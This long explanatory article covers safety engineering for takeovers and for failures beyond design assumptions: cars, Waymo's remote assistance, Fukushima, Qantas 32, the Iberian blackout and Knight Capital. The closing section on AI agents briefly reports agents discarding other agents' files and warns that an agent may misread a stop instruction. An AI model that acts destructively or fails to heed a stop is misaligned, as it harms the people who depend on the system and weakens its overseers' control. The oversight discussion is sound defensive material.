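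In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues found a mean takeover time of only about 2.7 seconds, although the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster in more urgent situations and more slowly when using a handheld device. A short takeover time may therefore reflect the urgency of the situation rather than the ease of the takeover.

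Drivers can need much longer to regain steady control than to respond. In *Transition to Manual*, Merat and colleagues (2014) switched off the automation in a driving simulator and measured how well drivers kept their position in the lane. The drivers' steering took around 35 to 40 seconds to settle. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 100 metres before a driver who takes 2.7 seconds responds, and 1.3 to 1.4 kilometres in 35 to 40 seconds. This was one simulator study, and a driver who wanders within the lane may still be driving safely, but has less margin if they need to swerve.

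A newer experiment, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), treats stabilising the car as a separate task. Participants in a simulated car on a two-lane motorway did a memory task while the automation drove. When the car was seven seconds from a crash blocking the road, it asked them to take over. They had to move into the left lane, pass the crash and return to the right lane. They gave control back to the automation only when they had stabilised the car and thought it was safe. The researchers also asked how many seconds more or less they would have liked, on a scale from minus 10 to plus 10, since timing alone would not show whether a driver who completed the manoeuvre had felt rushed.

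The time a driver has to take over depends on what the automation does after it issues the demand. Under Regulation 157, a car travelling at 130 km/h and seven seconds from a crash would be 253 metres from the obstacle. It could not drive on for ten seconds while waiting for the driver to respond, because it would have to start braking within about 2.5 seconds to stop within the normal braking limit. If the car slows down as soon as it issues the demand, the driver has longer to look around.

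Regulation 157 also requires the car to make sure that the driver has control of the steering when he turns the system off, for example by checking that he is holding the wheel. This prevents the car from handing over to nobody, but holding the wheel doesn't show that the driver has adequate control. Designers can allow for this by reducing steering support gradually and keeping emergency braking on after the takeover. In a test, researchers should record at least when the driver touches the controls, when he first gives a deliberate input, and when his speed and lane position have settled. If they record only the first, they would give a good score to a pilot who took the controls quickly but never regained control of the aircraft, as happened on Air France 447.

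### Rules for cars with and without a fallback driver

Regulation 157 covers only lane-keeping systems, so regulators have been writing rules for other kinds of automated driving. In June 2026, a UN forum approved new global rules in two forms, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation, because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft UN Regulation on 30 July. The draft will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement that covers it object, so it cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027.

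AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle security company, explains that the framework separates features that need a fallback user from those that do not. If a fallback user is asked to take over and does not respond, the vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition by itself. Session reports on GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* add that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits systems that change often, but an approval authority will have to decide whether evidence that drivers touch the wheel quickly is enough, or whether the manufacturer must show that they regain control.

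The European Commission set the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It amended them in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adding requirements for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. Such a car must go directly to its minimal risk condition if it detects misuse or damage. A driver can then switch to manual mode and drive it away. The operating manual must name the people responsible for each role and include strategies for unexpected incidents. With these requirements in place, the Commission intends to let manufacturers sell self-parking cars in unlimited numbers, while other driverless vehicles have been limited to 1,500 registrations per type each year.

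The United States does not belong to the agreement behind the draft UN Regulation, but it takes part in a parallel agreement. NHTSA, the American regulator, asked for public comments on the draft in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

### When the person taking over is somewhere else

A driverless taxi has no driver to alert, so it may request help from a remote operator. In remote assistance, the car keeps driving and a person gives it information or advice. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes over a radio link. Remote drivers have to complete all five steps of a takeover using only what the car sends them. Remote assistants may only have to answer a question, but they still need to understand the scene well enough to answer it.

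The connection to a remote operator can fail while an automated car depends on it. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe a car that loses its connection while a remote operator is guiding it through a construction site. The operator can no longer control the car, and the automation may be unable to stop it safely because it was not designed for construction sites. The car might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the car behind runs into it.

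Companies currently choose where to allow remote driving mainly by network quality. Brettin and colleagues consider it almost impossible to guarantee a reliable enough connection, so they would allow remote driving only where the car can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without the link. Several of them had earlier simulated a disconnected car braking in a straight line on a city street. They varied how hard it braked and how fast the driver behind reacted, and concluded that straight-line braking could be unsafe. Their proposal is a concept with a worked example and still needs testing on the road, but it meets the third test of a safe state because the car can reach safety without the component that failed.

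### Waymo and the San Francisco blackout

In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis had a suitable rule, which was to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. The rule applied regardless of why the light was off.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the taxis sometimes sent staff requests to confirm that a choice was safe. With so many signals dark at once, these requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Some taxis waited a long time for a response and added to the congestion. As the outage went on, Waymo paused its service, had the taxis pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

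Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars. They had worked in smaller outages, and the company said it was changing them to suit its larger fleet. It also began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. It did not publish the number of requests or staff, or how long the cars waited.

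In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written before Waymo's account and updated afterwards, Smith considered other explanations. The mobile network might have failed, the cars might have rejected the staff's suggestions, or the company might have managed its queue badly. Waymo's account confirms the backlog but does not rule out that these other problems made it worse. Smith also noticed in pictures of the jams that some taxis were blocking others, so staff who handled each taxi separately could answer a car's request without freeing it.

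### How the queue grows

In an invented example of how fast this can happen, a company has 800 cars and 20 remote staff, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Each person can answer 120 requests an hour, so together they can answer 2,400.

| | Ordinary hour | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per car | 1 | 10 |
| Requests from the whole fleet | 800 | 8,000 |
| Requests the staff can answer | 2,400 | 2,400 |
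| Requests added to the queue per hour | None | 5,600 |

After 15 minutes of the blackout, 1,400 requests are waiting. The staff can answer 2,400 an hour, so a new request waits about 35 minutes.

This calculation assumes that cars keep making requests at the same rate, so that by then each has nearly two unanswered requests on average. That could happen if they repeat their requests, or if they drive on and request help with the next junction. If each car instead stops until it gets an answer, the queue levels off at 560 cars, because the other 240 make 2,400 requests an hour, which is as many as the staff can answer. The wait is then only about 14 minutes, but 70 percent of the fleet is stopped in the street.

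The company could not predict this from its records of ordinary days, because the blackout gives every car the same problem at the same time. When cars run into trouble independently, the staff receive about 200 requests in a typical 15 minutes, usually give or take 14, and can answer 600. A manager looking at those figures might reasonably conclude that the company has too many staff.

The delay also continues after the blackout ends. If requests drop back to 800 per hour after the first 15 minutes, the staff need more than 50 minutes to clear the queue, unless the software deletes questions about lights that are working again.

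### Designing for many requests and no answer

A company should calculate how many staff it would need during an event that affects the whole fleet, such as a blackout, a snowstorm or a faulty map update. In the example, it would need 67 people just to keep up. Hiring 47 more people for a rare event is expensive, so reducing the number of requests is usually better. If many cars need to know whether the same signal is dark, one answer can serve them all. With 250 dark junctions and each confirmation valid for ten minutes, the staff would face 1,500 requests an hour, which is within their capacity. Cars cannot share an answer about whether it is safe to cross, because that also depends on the traffic at that moment.

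The staff also need an order of priority. A car on a tram line or in front of a fire station should come before one parked at the kerb, and a car that blocks five others should come before those five. If a car can reject a suggestion, the staff need to see why and have another option, such as sending someone to collect the car.

Companies should decide in advance when to stop sending out cars. A state-based rule would use the length of the queue, so nobody would first have to find out whether a power cut or a software fault is filling it. If no car should wait more than two minutes, the limit in the example is 80 requests. The queue reaches that limit in less than a minute, so a computer has to suspend new trips. The company should also arrange with the city beforehand for enough places to park the cars already on the road.

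Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had already called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and retrieval crews, and cars that obstruct roads. A blackout can cause these problems together, because it can turn off traffic lights and disable mobile network masts. A second mobile network helps only if its masts have a separate power supply. To test its plan, a company should disconnect a large part of a simulated fleet while the traffic lights are out, then reconnect all the cars at once. This would show whether the reconnected cars send hundreds of old requests within a few seconds.

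Operators also need to know what happened while they were out of contact. Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations*, discuss a port where the automation loses contact with its supervisors as several container ships approach. If it stops all docking, the ships queue up. If it follows the old schedule, it may ignore worsening weather or a ship with an emergency. They suggest research into automation that can take over temporarily, record its decisions and flag those it made with incomplete information. When the connection returns, an operator could start with the flagged decisions instead of reconstructing everything. Their workshop paper sets out research questions, and they have not tested such a system.

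Every request a car sends to a remote operator needs a deadline and an action for the car to take if nobody answers. That action must be justified without the answer, so designers first have to decide whether the answer is necessary for safety or only an extra precaution. If a car cannot tell whether a cable lying across the road is live, it needs an answer, so it should stay back and look for another route or a place to park. If it has already identified that a traffic signal is out and has a safe way to cross, it can treat the junction as a four-way stop after the deadline.

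The car should also send its request early and choose where to wait. At 40 km/h, a request sent 350 metres before a junction gives the staff about half a minute to answer before the car arrives. If they haven't answered by then, the car can stop before the junction or turn into a side street, but it should not wait in the junction.

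## Preparing for conditions outside the design basis

A driverless taxi that gets no answer from its remote staff still has its own sensors, brakes and battery. In March 2011, by contrast, the operators of Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast, lost their gauges, lights and most of their pumps within minutes.

An event outside the design basis can disable, at the same time, equipment that normally fails separately. One large flood may stop every diesel generator in a basement, reach the batteries that power the gauges and block the road that repair crews need. The procedures may then be useless, because their writers assumed that operators could read the gauges and move the valves.

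### The isolation condenser at Fukushima

Three of Fukushima Daiichi's six boiling water reactors were running when an earthquake struck at 2:46 p.m. on 11 March. They shut down automatically, and diesel generators replaced the lost grid supply. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the plant. Unit 1 lost its generators and batteries, and the panels in its control room went dark.

Unit 1 had two isolation condensers, which can cool a reactor for several hours without pumps. Steam rises from the vessel into tubes inside a tank of cold water, condenses and runs back down to the vessel. The water in the tank slowly boils away, and its steam leaves through vents in the building wall. The condensers need no power while they run, but their valves must be open.

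The condensers had started automatically after the earthquake and cooled the reactor so quickly that the operators shut them off after about 11 minutes to stay within a limit of 55 °C per hour. The operators then used one condenser in short bursts by opening and closing a valve. They had just closed the valve when the tsunami arrived.

The designers wanted the valves to close if a condenser pipe broke, so that steam would not escape from the containment. The detection circuit signalled a break by losing its voltage, so when the batteries flooded, it falsely signalled a break and other valves began to close as well. Closed valves were the safe state for a broken pipe, but in a blackout they cut off the core's cooling.

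The operators on shift could not see the valve positions from the control room, and none of them had operated the condensers before that day. Late in the afternoon, workers saw a little steam from the vents, and the plant's emergency centre, in another building, took this as a sign that a condenser was running. At 6:18 p.m. a few indicator lamps came back on and showed closed valves. The operators opened two of them and saw steam, but it soon stopped. They feared that the tank had run dry and closed one valve again. The emergency centre did not learn of this and still believed that the reactor was being cooled.

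At 9:19 p.m. workers got the water gauge working with improvised batteries. It showed the water 20 centimetres above the top of the fuel, but the fuel had probably been uncovered for about three hours. The gauge compared the water in the vessel with a reference column of water beside it, and heat had boiled some of the reference column away, so the reading was too high. Shortly before midnight, workers powered another gauge and found that the containment pressure was about six times atmospheric pressure. The plant manager, Masao Yoshida, only then concluded that the condenser was probably not working.

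The crews at Three Mile Island also trusted a misleading water-level reading, but they had hundreds of other displays to check it against. The emergency centre at Fukushima had only one false reading and a faint plume of steam, and the two seemed to confirm each other.

A state-based procedure therefore needs a rule for a state that nobody can measure. A cautious rule is to treat a safety function as lost unless recent evidence confirms that it is working. At Unit 1, this would have made finding another source of water urgent from the start. It might not have saved the core, because the reactor was at about 70 bar and the fire engines could pump water in only at about 10 bar. Following the rule can also divert scarce workers to a reactor that is fine, which matters when three are in trouble at once.

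### Portable pumps and standard connections

A higher sea wall protects a plant against a larger tsunami, but not against an earthquake or a fire. Regulators therefore also asked how a plant could keep its fuel cool after losing its normal equipment for any reason. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Accident Management Insights after the Fukushima Daiichi NPP Accident* (2014) recommends cooling equipment that does not depend on the plant's normal or emergency power or its usual cooling water, such as a diesel-driven pump that draws water from another source.

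American plants call their version FLEX. Its planners start from a condition: the plant has lost its mains and generator power and normal access to its cooling water. The crew then works in three phases:

1. They use installed equipment that can run without that power, such as a pump driven by the reactor's own steam, and switch off less important equipment to save the batteries.
2. They connect portable pumps and generators from a store on the site.
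3. They bring in more equipment from national centres in Memphis and Phoenix, which aim to deliver within about 24 hours.

Each plant has at least two connection points for the main portable equipment, in case debris blocks one, and standard fittings that let the plant use equipment from elsewhere. At Fukushima, workers spent hours laying a heavy cable about 200 metres long from a generator truck. They finished on the afternoon of 12 March, minutes before hydrogen from Unit 1's damaged core exploded and wrecked the cable. A ready-made connection would have saved much of the time spent laying it.

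In 2012 the NRC ordered plants to adopt such strategies, and in 2019 it made the requirement permanent in 10 CFR 50.155. Plants must be able to maintain or restore core cooling, spent fuel pool cooling and containment functions. They must also arrange for outside help and be able to read the pool's water level remotely.

The crew has to judge early on that the power will not return soon, but it doesn't need to know why the power failed. In an invented example, the batteries last 4 hours at full load and 10 hours at reduced load. If the crew reduces the load immediately, it has 10 hours to connect a generator. If it first waits 2 hours, hoping the grid will recover, it uses half the charge. The rest lasts 5 hours at reduced load, which makes 7 hours in total, 3 fewer than if the crew had acted immediately.

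FLEX also depends on some equipment surviving. Its basic plan assumes that the batteries still work, which was not true at Unit 1. In case they fail, the industry's guidance asks each plant to prepare instructions for reading key instruments with a portable meter and for running vital equipment without its control power. The federal rule requires plants to protect the portable equipment only against natural hazards up to the size assumed in their design basis. A larger flood could therefore reach both the installed pumps and the portable ones, unless the plant stores the portable ones on higher ground or in separate places. Portable pumps work only at low pressure, so the crew must first release steam from the reactor through valves that need power or compressed gas.

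It is hard to estimate whether workers could do all this in time. The IAEA's *Attributes of Full Scope Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment (PSA)* (2016) acknowledges that Fukushima showed the need to consider harsh surroundings when estimating how reliably people act, but leaves the subject out because the methods needed more work.

France's plants keep three groups of backup equipment, according to ASNR's *Complementary safety assessments*. The first is for accidents beyond the original design that EDF has analysed in its safety cases, the second is mobile equipment for the accident procedures, and the third is mobile equipment that emergency teams can request. After Fukushima, inspectors had several sites simulate a procedure for lost power supplies and found the exercises satisfactory on the whole, but records at one site, Civaux, showed that staff did not test the procedure regularly.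 At some plants, inspectors also found corroded pipes and water leaking into fuel stores, which could contaminate the fuel and make pumps unusable.

### When saving the core is no longer the aim

Portable equipment may arrive too late to keep the fuel intact. The French state-based procedures, like the old procedure U1, are meant to prevent or delay melting. Once the core begins to melt, severe accident guidelines apply, and the main aim is to keep the radioactive material inside the containment.

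The actions then have serious drawbacks. Water cools the damaged fuel, but the steam it produces reacts with the hot metal casing to form hydrogen, which can explode. Releasing gas from the containment keeps it from bursting, but may spread radioactivity outside. The guidelines therefore leave more to judgement than emergency procedures do. They set out what an action might achieve and what harm it might do, and the people in charge compare the two. No one has to work out whether a flood, a pipe break or a fire led to the melting.

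ASNR explains that at this point in France, the control room follows the first steps in its severe accident guide to protect the containment, then hands responsibility to the emergency teams, who have their own guide. This makes sense because operators are busy with the plant, while a decision to release radioactive gas affects people for miles around and needs engineers who have time to compare the options.

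It also assumes that the teams have arrived, can communicate with the control room and receive an accurate account of the plant. At Fukushima, the emergency centre misunderstood the state of the plant because one valve closure went unreported. A handover should therefore distinguish what someone has measured from what people believe, and give the time of each measurement. At Paluel, the inspectors found that the plant needed to make its severe accident documents easier to access in the control room.

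The Nuclear Energy Agency recommends that plants specify and justify these transitions between sets of instructions. It also recommends guidelines for accidents at several reactors at once, for damaged roads and communications, and for using equipment in ways its designers did not intend. Instruments may have to survive heat and radiation for months. In the United States, the NRC considered making severe accident guidelines compulsory but left that requirement out of its 2019 rule, so plants maintain the guidelines under a voluntary industry commitment.

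### Displays that show the physical balance

Control-room displays can also prepare operators for unfamiliar faults. Designers usually work out which events an operator might face and what information each one requires. In ecological interface design, they start with the physical laws and limits that govern the plant and draw these on the screen. Operators can then directly see the mass and energy balances that the French engineers used to define their plant states.

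Suppose a tank receives 50 kilograms of water a second and supplies 40 to a pump, but its level stays steady. Each reading looks normal on a conventional display. An ecological display might draw the two flows as bars joined by a line whose slope shows how fast the level should rise. The operator would see that the level should be rising but isn't. Either 10 kilograms a second are leaving by an unmeasured route or one of the readings is wrong. The display doesn't identify the fault, but it shows that there is one before any reading crosses an alarm limit.

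Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested this with six licensed crews in a full-scale boiling water reactor simulator at Halden. They compared ecological displays with computer versions of the plant's old panels and with improved computer versions. The new displays covered only the turbine side, so the results apply only to the turbine operators.

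Each crew went through six scenarios. Plant procedures could resolve the faults in only three. In every scenario, a fault developed for five to ten minutes without an alarm, and the crew then spent 30 to 40 minutes dealing with it. An expert awarded points for actions that specialists had chosen in advance, and the researchers adjusted the scores for workload.

The ecological displays clearly helped operators notice an unanticipated fault before the first alarm. In the other situations, the differences between displays were negligible. If the displays did not differ in this way, a pattern at least this strong would appear by chance in about 2 percent of such trials (F(2,9) = 6.08, p = 0.02). This pattern accounted for 12 percent of the variation in the scores.

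Lau and colleagues had also expected the displays to help operators deal with unanticipated faults after the alarm, but the displays did not help. The alarms were the same on all three displays, so every crew knew that something was wrong. Knowing that water is missing also doesn't tell an operator which valve to close. The trial was small, and the expert who scored the crews watched them work, so he or she could presumably see which display they had. The operators also had only about seven hours of training on unfamiliar displays, which may have lowered their scores.

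Operators can check a gauge against a simple heat and water balance without a special display. Unit 1 at Fukushima produced 1,380 megawatts of heat at full power. At 1 percent of that, decay heat boils away about 33 tonnes of water an hour at the reactor's normal pressure. With no cooling and no fresh water for nearly six hours, the reactor would have lost far more water than normally stands above the fuel, so a gauge that showed the fuel covered had to be wrong. But operators can draw this conclusion only if they know that the isolation condenser has stopped. The emergency centre thought it was running, so the reading looked plausible to the staff there.

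### Counting what still works on Qantas Flight 32

On 4 November 2010, an engine exploded on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 carrying 469 people, a few minutes after it left Singapore for Sydney. Pieces of a turbine disc tore through the wing and damaged wiring, hydraulic lines and fuel tanks. The cockpit display listed dozens of faults, many with a procedure attached, and the crew spent about 50 minutes working through them while circling near the airport.

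The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later said that he had lost track of how the failures fitted together, so he stopped trying to follow everything that had broken and asked what still worked. To land, he needed enough thrust, control of pitch and roll, wheels, brakes and a long enough runway. This list is much shorter than the list of faults, and it stays the same whatever has damaged the aircraft. It resembles the six state functions of a French reactor.

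The crew tested this inventory before relying on it. They checked how the aircraft handled at a safe height and calculated that it could stop with about 100 metres of runway to spare. They also decided against further fuel transfers between tanks. The display called for these transfers, but the procedure was written for undamaged pipes, and the crew doubted that the fuel system was intact.

They landed safely, but after the aircraft stopped, fuel was leaking near very hot brakes and one engine would not shut down. The crew judged that the passengers were safer on board than on the slides, and kept them there until firefighters had dealt with the fuel.

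It helped that this crew had five pilots in the cockpit, an aircraft that remained controllable and, unlike the crew of Air France 447, plenty of time. They also still needed the fault list alongside the inventory to know which brakes and control surfaces they could not count on. A display could combine the two by showing, for each function needed to land, what remains and which reading or test confirms it.

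### Low frequency and high voltage in Spain

Power grids have an automatic defence called load shedding, which works the same way whether a storm, a fire or a software fault has stopped the power stations. When supply drops below demand, the grid's frequency falls below its normal 50 cycles a second. Relays then disconnect some customers in stages until supply and demand match again.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 began with voltage problems. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of equipment without doing useful work. Equipment lowers the voltage nearby when it absorbs reactive power and raises it when it produces reactive power. Long transmission lines produce more reactive power than they absorb when they carry little current.

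*Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, describes the half hour before the collapse. Power and voltage began to oscillate at 12:03 p.m., and control-room staff followed their protocol by connecting more lines and cutting exports to France, which damped the oscillations but raised the voltage. They also disconnected shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage was low at the time. A little later, they asked a gas-fired power station in the south to help control the voltage, but it needed an hour and a half to start.

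At 12:32 p.m. the voltage was rising quickly, and only about 58 percent of the shunt reactor capacity was connected. Staff had to switch the coils by hand. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a set of briefing slides, sets out most of the steps that followed:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts. |
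| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, with 355 megawatts of generation. |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz. |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnected in several provinces. |
| 12:33:19 | The frequency fell, and Spain and Portugal began to lose step with the rest of Europe. Load shedding started. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco were out. |
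| 12:33:24 | The last link to France failed, and the system collapsed. |

Spanish rules made most wind and solar plants absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that with a typical setting, the first 500-megawatt drop in output removed about 100 megavars of reactive power absorption. The disconnection of the transformer near Granada removed another 165 megavars. Each loss raised the voltage elsewhere, which disconnected more plants.

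ENTSO-E's panel found that automatic load-shedding schemes activated in both countries but could not stop the blackout because overvoltage was driving it. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the panel also confirmed that the schemes had performed as required. They were designed to protect the grid against a shortage of generation, but by the time the frequency dropped, high voltage was already disconnecting the generators.

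Load shedding may even have made matters worse. The machines in homes and factories absorb reactive power, and supplying them puts load on the transmission lines. In the lecture *Iberian blackout*, Bialek (2026), a power engineer at Imperial College London, says that disconnecting customers removed some of that absorption, raised the voltage further and caused more generators to trip. According to the trade publication Modern Power Systems, the Spanish government's inquiry found more cautiously that load shedding may have contributed. Neither source has a figure for the effect. There is therefore much stronger evidence that load shedding failed than that it did harm.

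Keeping more heavy generators spinning would not have been enough either. Their inertia slows changes in frequency, but the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronism with the rest of the European grid even with much more inertia.

Load shedding counters a fall in frequency whatever the cause, but it can harm other functions. It responds to frequency alone, without any check on those other effects, much as the crews at Three Mile Island responded to the pressurizer level. The protocol against oscillations had the same weakness. Blocking load shedding when the voltage is high would not solve the problem, because the frequency would keep falling. The grid needs a separate automatic defence that absorbs reactive power within seconds.

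The panel's simulations suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The panel recommends that generators respond to the voltage itself, that shunt reactors switch automatically, and that defence plans cover fast changes in voltage. Neither the larger reserves nor these measures require predicting which plant will disconnect first.

These measures depend on power stations behaving as the grid operator expects. Red Eléctrica (2025) blames conventional power stations that absorbed too little reactive power and plants that disconnected while the voltage was still within the legal range. The company has an interest in this explanation, and Spain's regulator has since opened proceedings against both it and power companies. But the panel also found protection settings that diverged from the rules and conventional plants that gave too little support. Red Eléctrica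 adds that the events far exceeded the N-1 criterion, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any one component. This criterion is part of a grid's design basis and, like a list of single accidents at a reactor, leaves out most combinations of failures.

### Dividing authority between AI and people

The final cascade was too fast for anyone to approve each action. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose four ways to divide authority between AI and people who run critical infrastructure:

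- Full automation, in which the AI acts alone within preset limits. They suggest it for tasks such as balancing a grid within milliseconds.
- Human on the loop, in which the AI acts and a person can interrupt or take over. This suits steady operation.
- Human in the loop, in which the AI must wait for approval. This suits decisions with serious consequences, such as how to restore service.
- Human in command, in which people set the goals and limits. This is for crises, especially unexpected ones.

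One system may use several of these at once. The proposal also fits the EU's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems but does not ban full automation of critical infrastructure.

Sharma and Pursiainen argue that people should stay in command of unexpected crises because AI may behave unpredictably in conditions unlike its training. They base this on earlier literature and test no system, and AI has been improving fast, so an infrastructure company should test the particular system it plans to use. They also accept that stress and information overload impair human judgement. When faced with something new, the crew of Flight 32 formed an accurate picture in time, but Fukushima's emergency centre did not.

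The Iberian blackout shows why it is hard to assign authority by type of event, because someone must first diagnose the event as unexpected. In the last half minute before the blackout, people could control the grid only through limits they had set beforehand. Those limits were mainly meant for low frequency, so calling the arrangement "human in command" would not have changed the outcome.

It would be more practical to assign authority according to the time available and whether people can undo the action. A computer could connect a shunt reactor without approval if it checks the voltage afterwards and an operator can reverse the action. Cutting off a hospital's power should require approval if there is time, and a rule agreed in advance if there is not. After the collapse, operators had hours to restore power. Several attempts to restart regions from their own power stations failed, so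 people had good reason to review each step.

An AI or a simpler program could also help before the emergency begins. Albustami and Taha's method repeatedly checks whether the next disconnection or switching action would push the voltage at any plant past its protection limit, and looks for a fast correction. In simulations, including one of a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the Spanish mechanism, it flagged every event that caused another plant to disconnect within the period it examined. They have not shown that it works on a real grid, where operators may not know every plant's settings, but it can mark plants whose data are too poor to judge. Operators could then keep a larger voltage margin around those plants, or not let the computer act there on its own.

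## Stopping and restoring software run by AI agents

Engineers can copy software, but not a reactor or an aircraft. If an AI agent (a program that uses a model such as Claude to plan and carry out tasks) damages a website, they may be able to restore yesterday's version without working out what the agent did. To do this safely, they need a copy that the agent could not reach and an accurate record of what they are replacing. They also have to deal with anything that has already left the system, such as a payment.

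### Thousands of changes in a few days

In May 2026, AI agents translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes supervising the work alone. The original had 535,496 lines of code. Up to 64 agents worked at once, and in 11 days they made 6,502 changes, not counting merges. In the busiest hour they made 695, about one every five seconds.

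Bun's maintainers may still understand it despite this speed. The agents translated the code almost line by line, and Sumner says that anyone who understands the old version understands the new one. He read much of the new version side by side with the original, and it passed a test suite with over a million checks. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so he is not a neutral judge. But the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the new version in his own copy of Anthropic's coding tool and concluded that it was running on millions of devices. The translation introduced 19 known faults, which the team has fixed.

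Even engineers who understand a program may not know which of several thousand changes broke it. They usually find out by testing a version from the middle of the sequence, ruling out the half of the changes that cannot contain the fault, and repeating. With 6,502 changes this takes at most 13 tests, but the tested versions have to run, and early in the translation into another programming language, none of the new code ran. Reading the code may not reveal the fault either. Most of the 19 faults came from lines that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. One piece of code ran in the developers' test builds but was missing from the released ones.

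The search also assumes that only the code has changed. If agents have also edited the database and people's permissions, Tuesday's code will be running with Thursday's data and permissions. Agents can also disrupt each other. Early in the translation, some ran commands that set aside or discarded files others were working on, and Sumner had to forbid those commands.

Engineers may be unable to reproduce the problem by giving the agent the same task again. Developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same request can get a different response, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from six other countries. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) adds that when such a system gets worse, the cause may be a change in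 its data, a change in its instructions, a hidden breach of a constraint or a failure that its training never covered.

### Knight Capital's rollback

Engineers who do not know the cause of a failure often undo the most recent change. On 1 August 2012, undoing a change made matters worse at Knight Capital, a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The software contained no AI. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order against the company by the SEC, the US market regulator.

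Knight had eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In the days before, a technician had installed new code on seven of them and missed the eighth. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. The old function was supposed to stop when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares and had not retested the function. When trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders to the market after customers' orders were complete.

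Senior staff saw a large position building up but could not quickly tell where it came from. Technicians looked for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began to run the old function too. If the eight servers shared the orders equally, the share of orders going to faulty servers rose from one eighth to all of them.

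Removing the new code makes sense if the technicians thought it was causing the trouble, but the SEC does not record what they believed or how much the rollback added to the loss. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

Knight could have stopped the trading without finding the eighth server. The system was sending out orders for far more shares than customers had requested, but no control compared the two. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight accumulated $6.65 billion in unwanted positions in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an enforced limit would have stopped the trading within a second. The company also had no procedure for deciding when technicians should disconnect a malfunctioning system from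 the market.

Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent Knight's staff information about the cause, in 97 emails that named the old function. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

### Six steps before anyone knows the cause

For software run by agents, a response keyed to the state of the system could go as follows:

1. Contain access. Someone cancels the agent's passwords and access tokens and cuts its connections. This has to work from outside the agent, because an agent that has misread its task may also misread an instruction to stop.
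2. Preserve evidence. The team copies the logs, the agent's instructions and outputs, and the damaged data to a place the agent cannot change. Restoring the system first could overwrite them.
3. Stop irreversible actions. Payments and emails may be waiting in a queue and will go out even after the agent has lost its access.
4. Restore a known-good version of the code, data, settings and permissions.
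5. Verify the core functions, for example that customers can log in and that recorded orders match the money received.
6. Investigate the cause.

The order of these steps can change. If money is being lost every second, someone has to stop the loss before anyone copies a log, though two people can do both at once. The first two steps are much easier with preparation. CISA recommends recording an AI system's inputs, outputs and timestamps under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines. Otherwise, an investigator may find that "admin" deleted a file but be unable to tell whether "admin" was a person or an agent.

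If the team does not know when the damage began, it can restore the last backup made before the agent gained access. Suppose an online shop backs up its database every hour. An agent gains permission to change the database at 10 a.m., and the shop discovers wrong prices at 3 p.m. The 10 a.m. backup predates anything the agent did. The 2 p.m. backup includes four more hours of orders, but it may also contain damage that nobody has noticed. The shop can restore the 10 a.m. backup and recover the later orders from its payment company's records.

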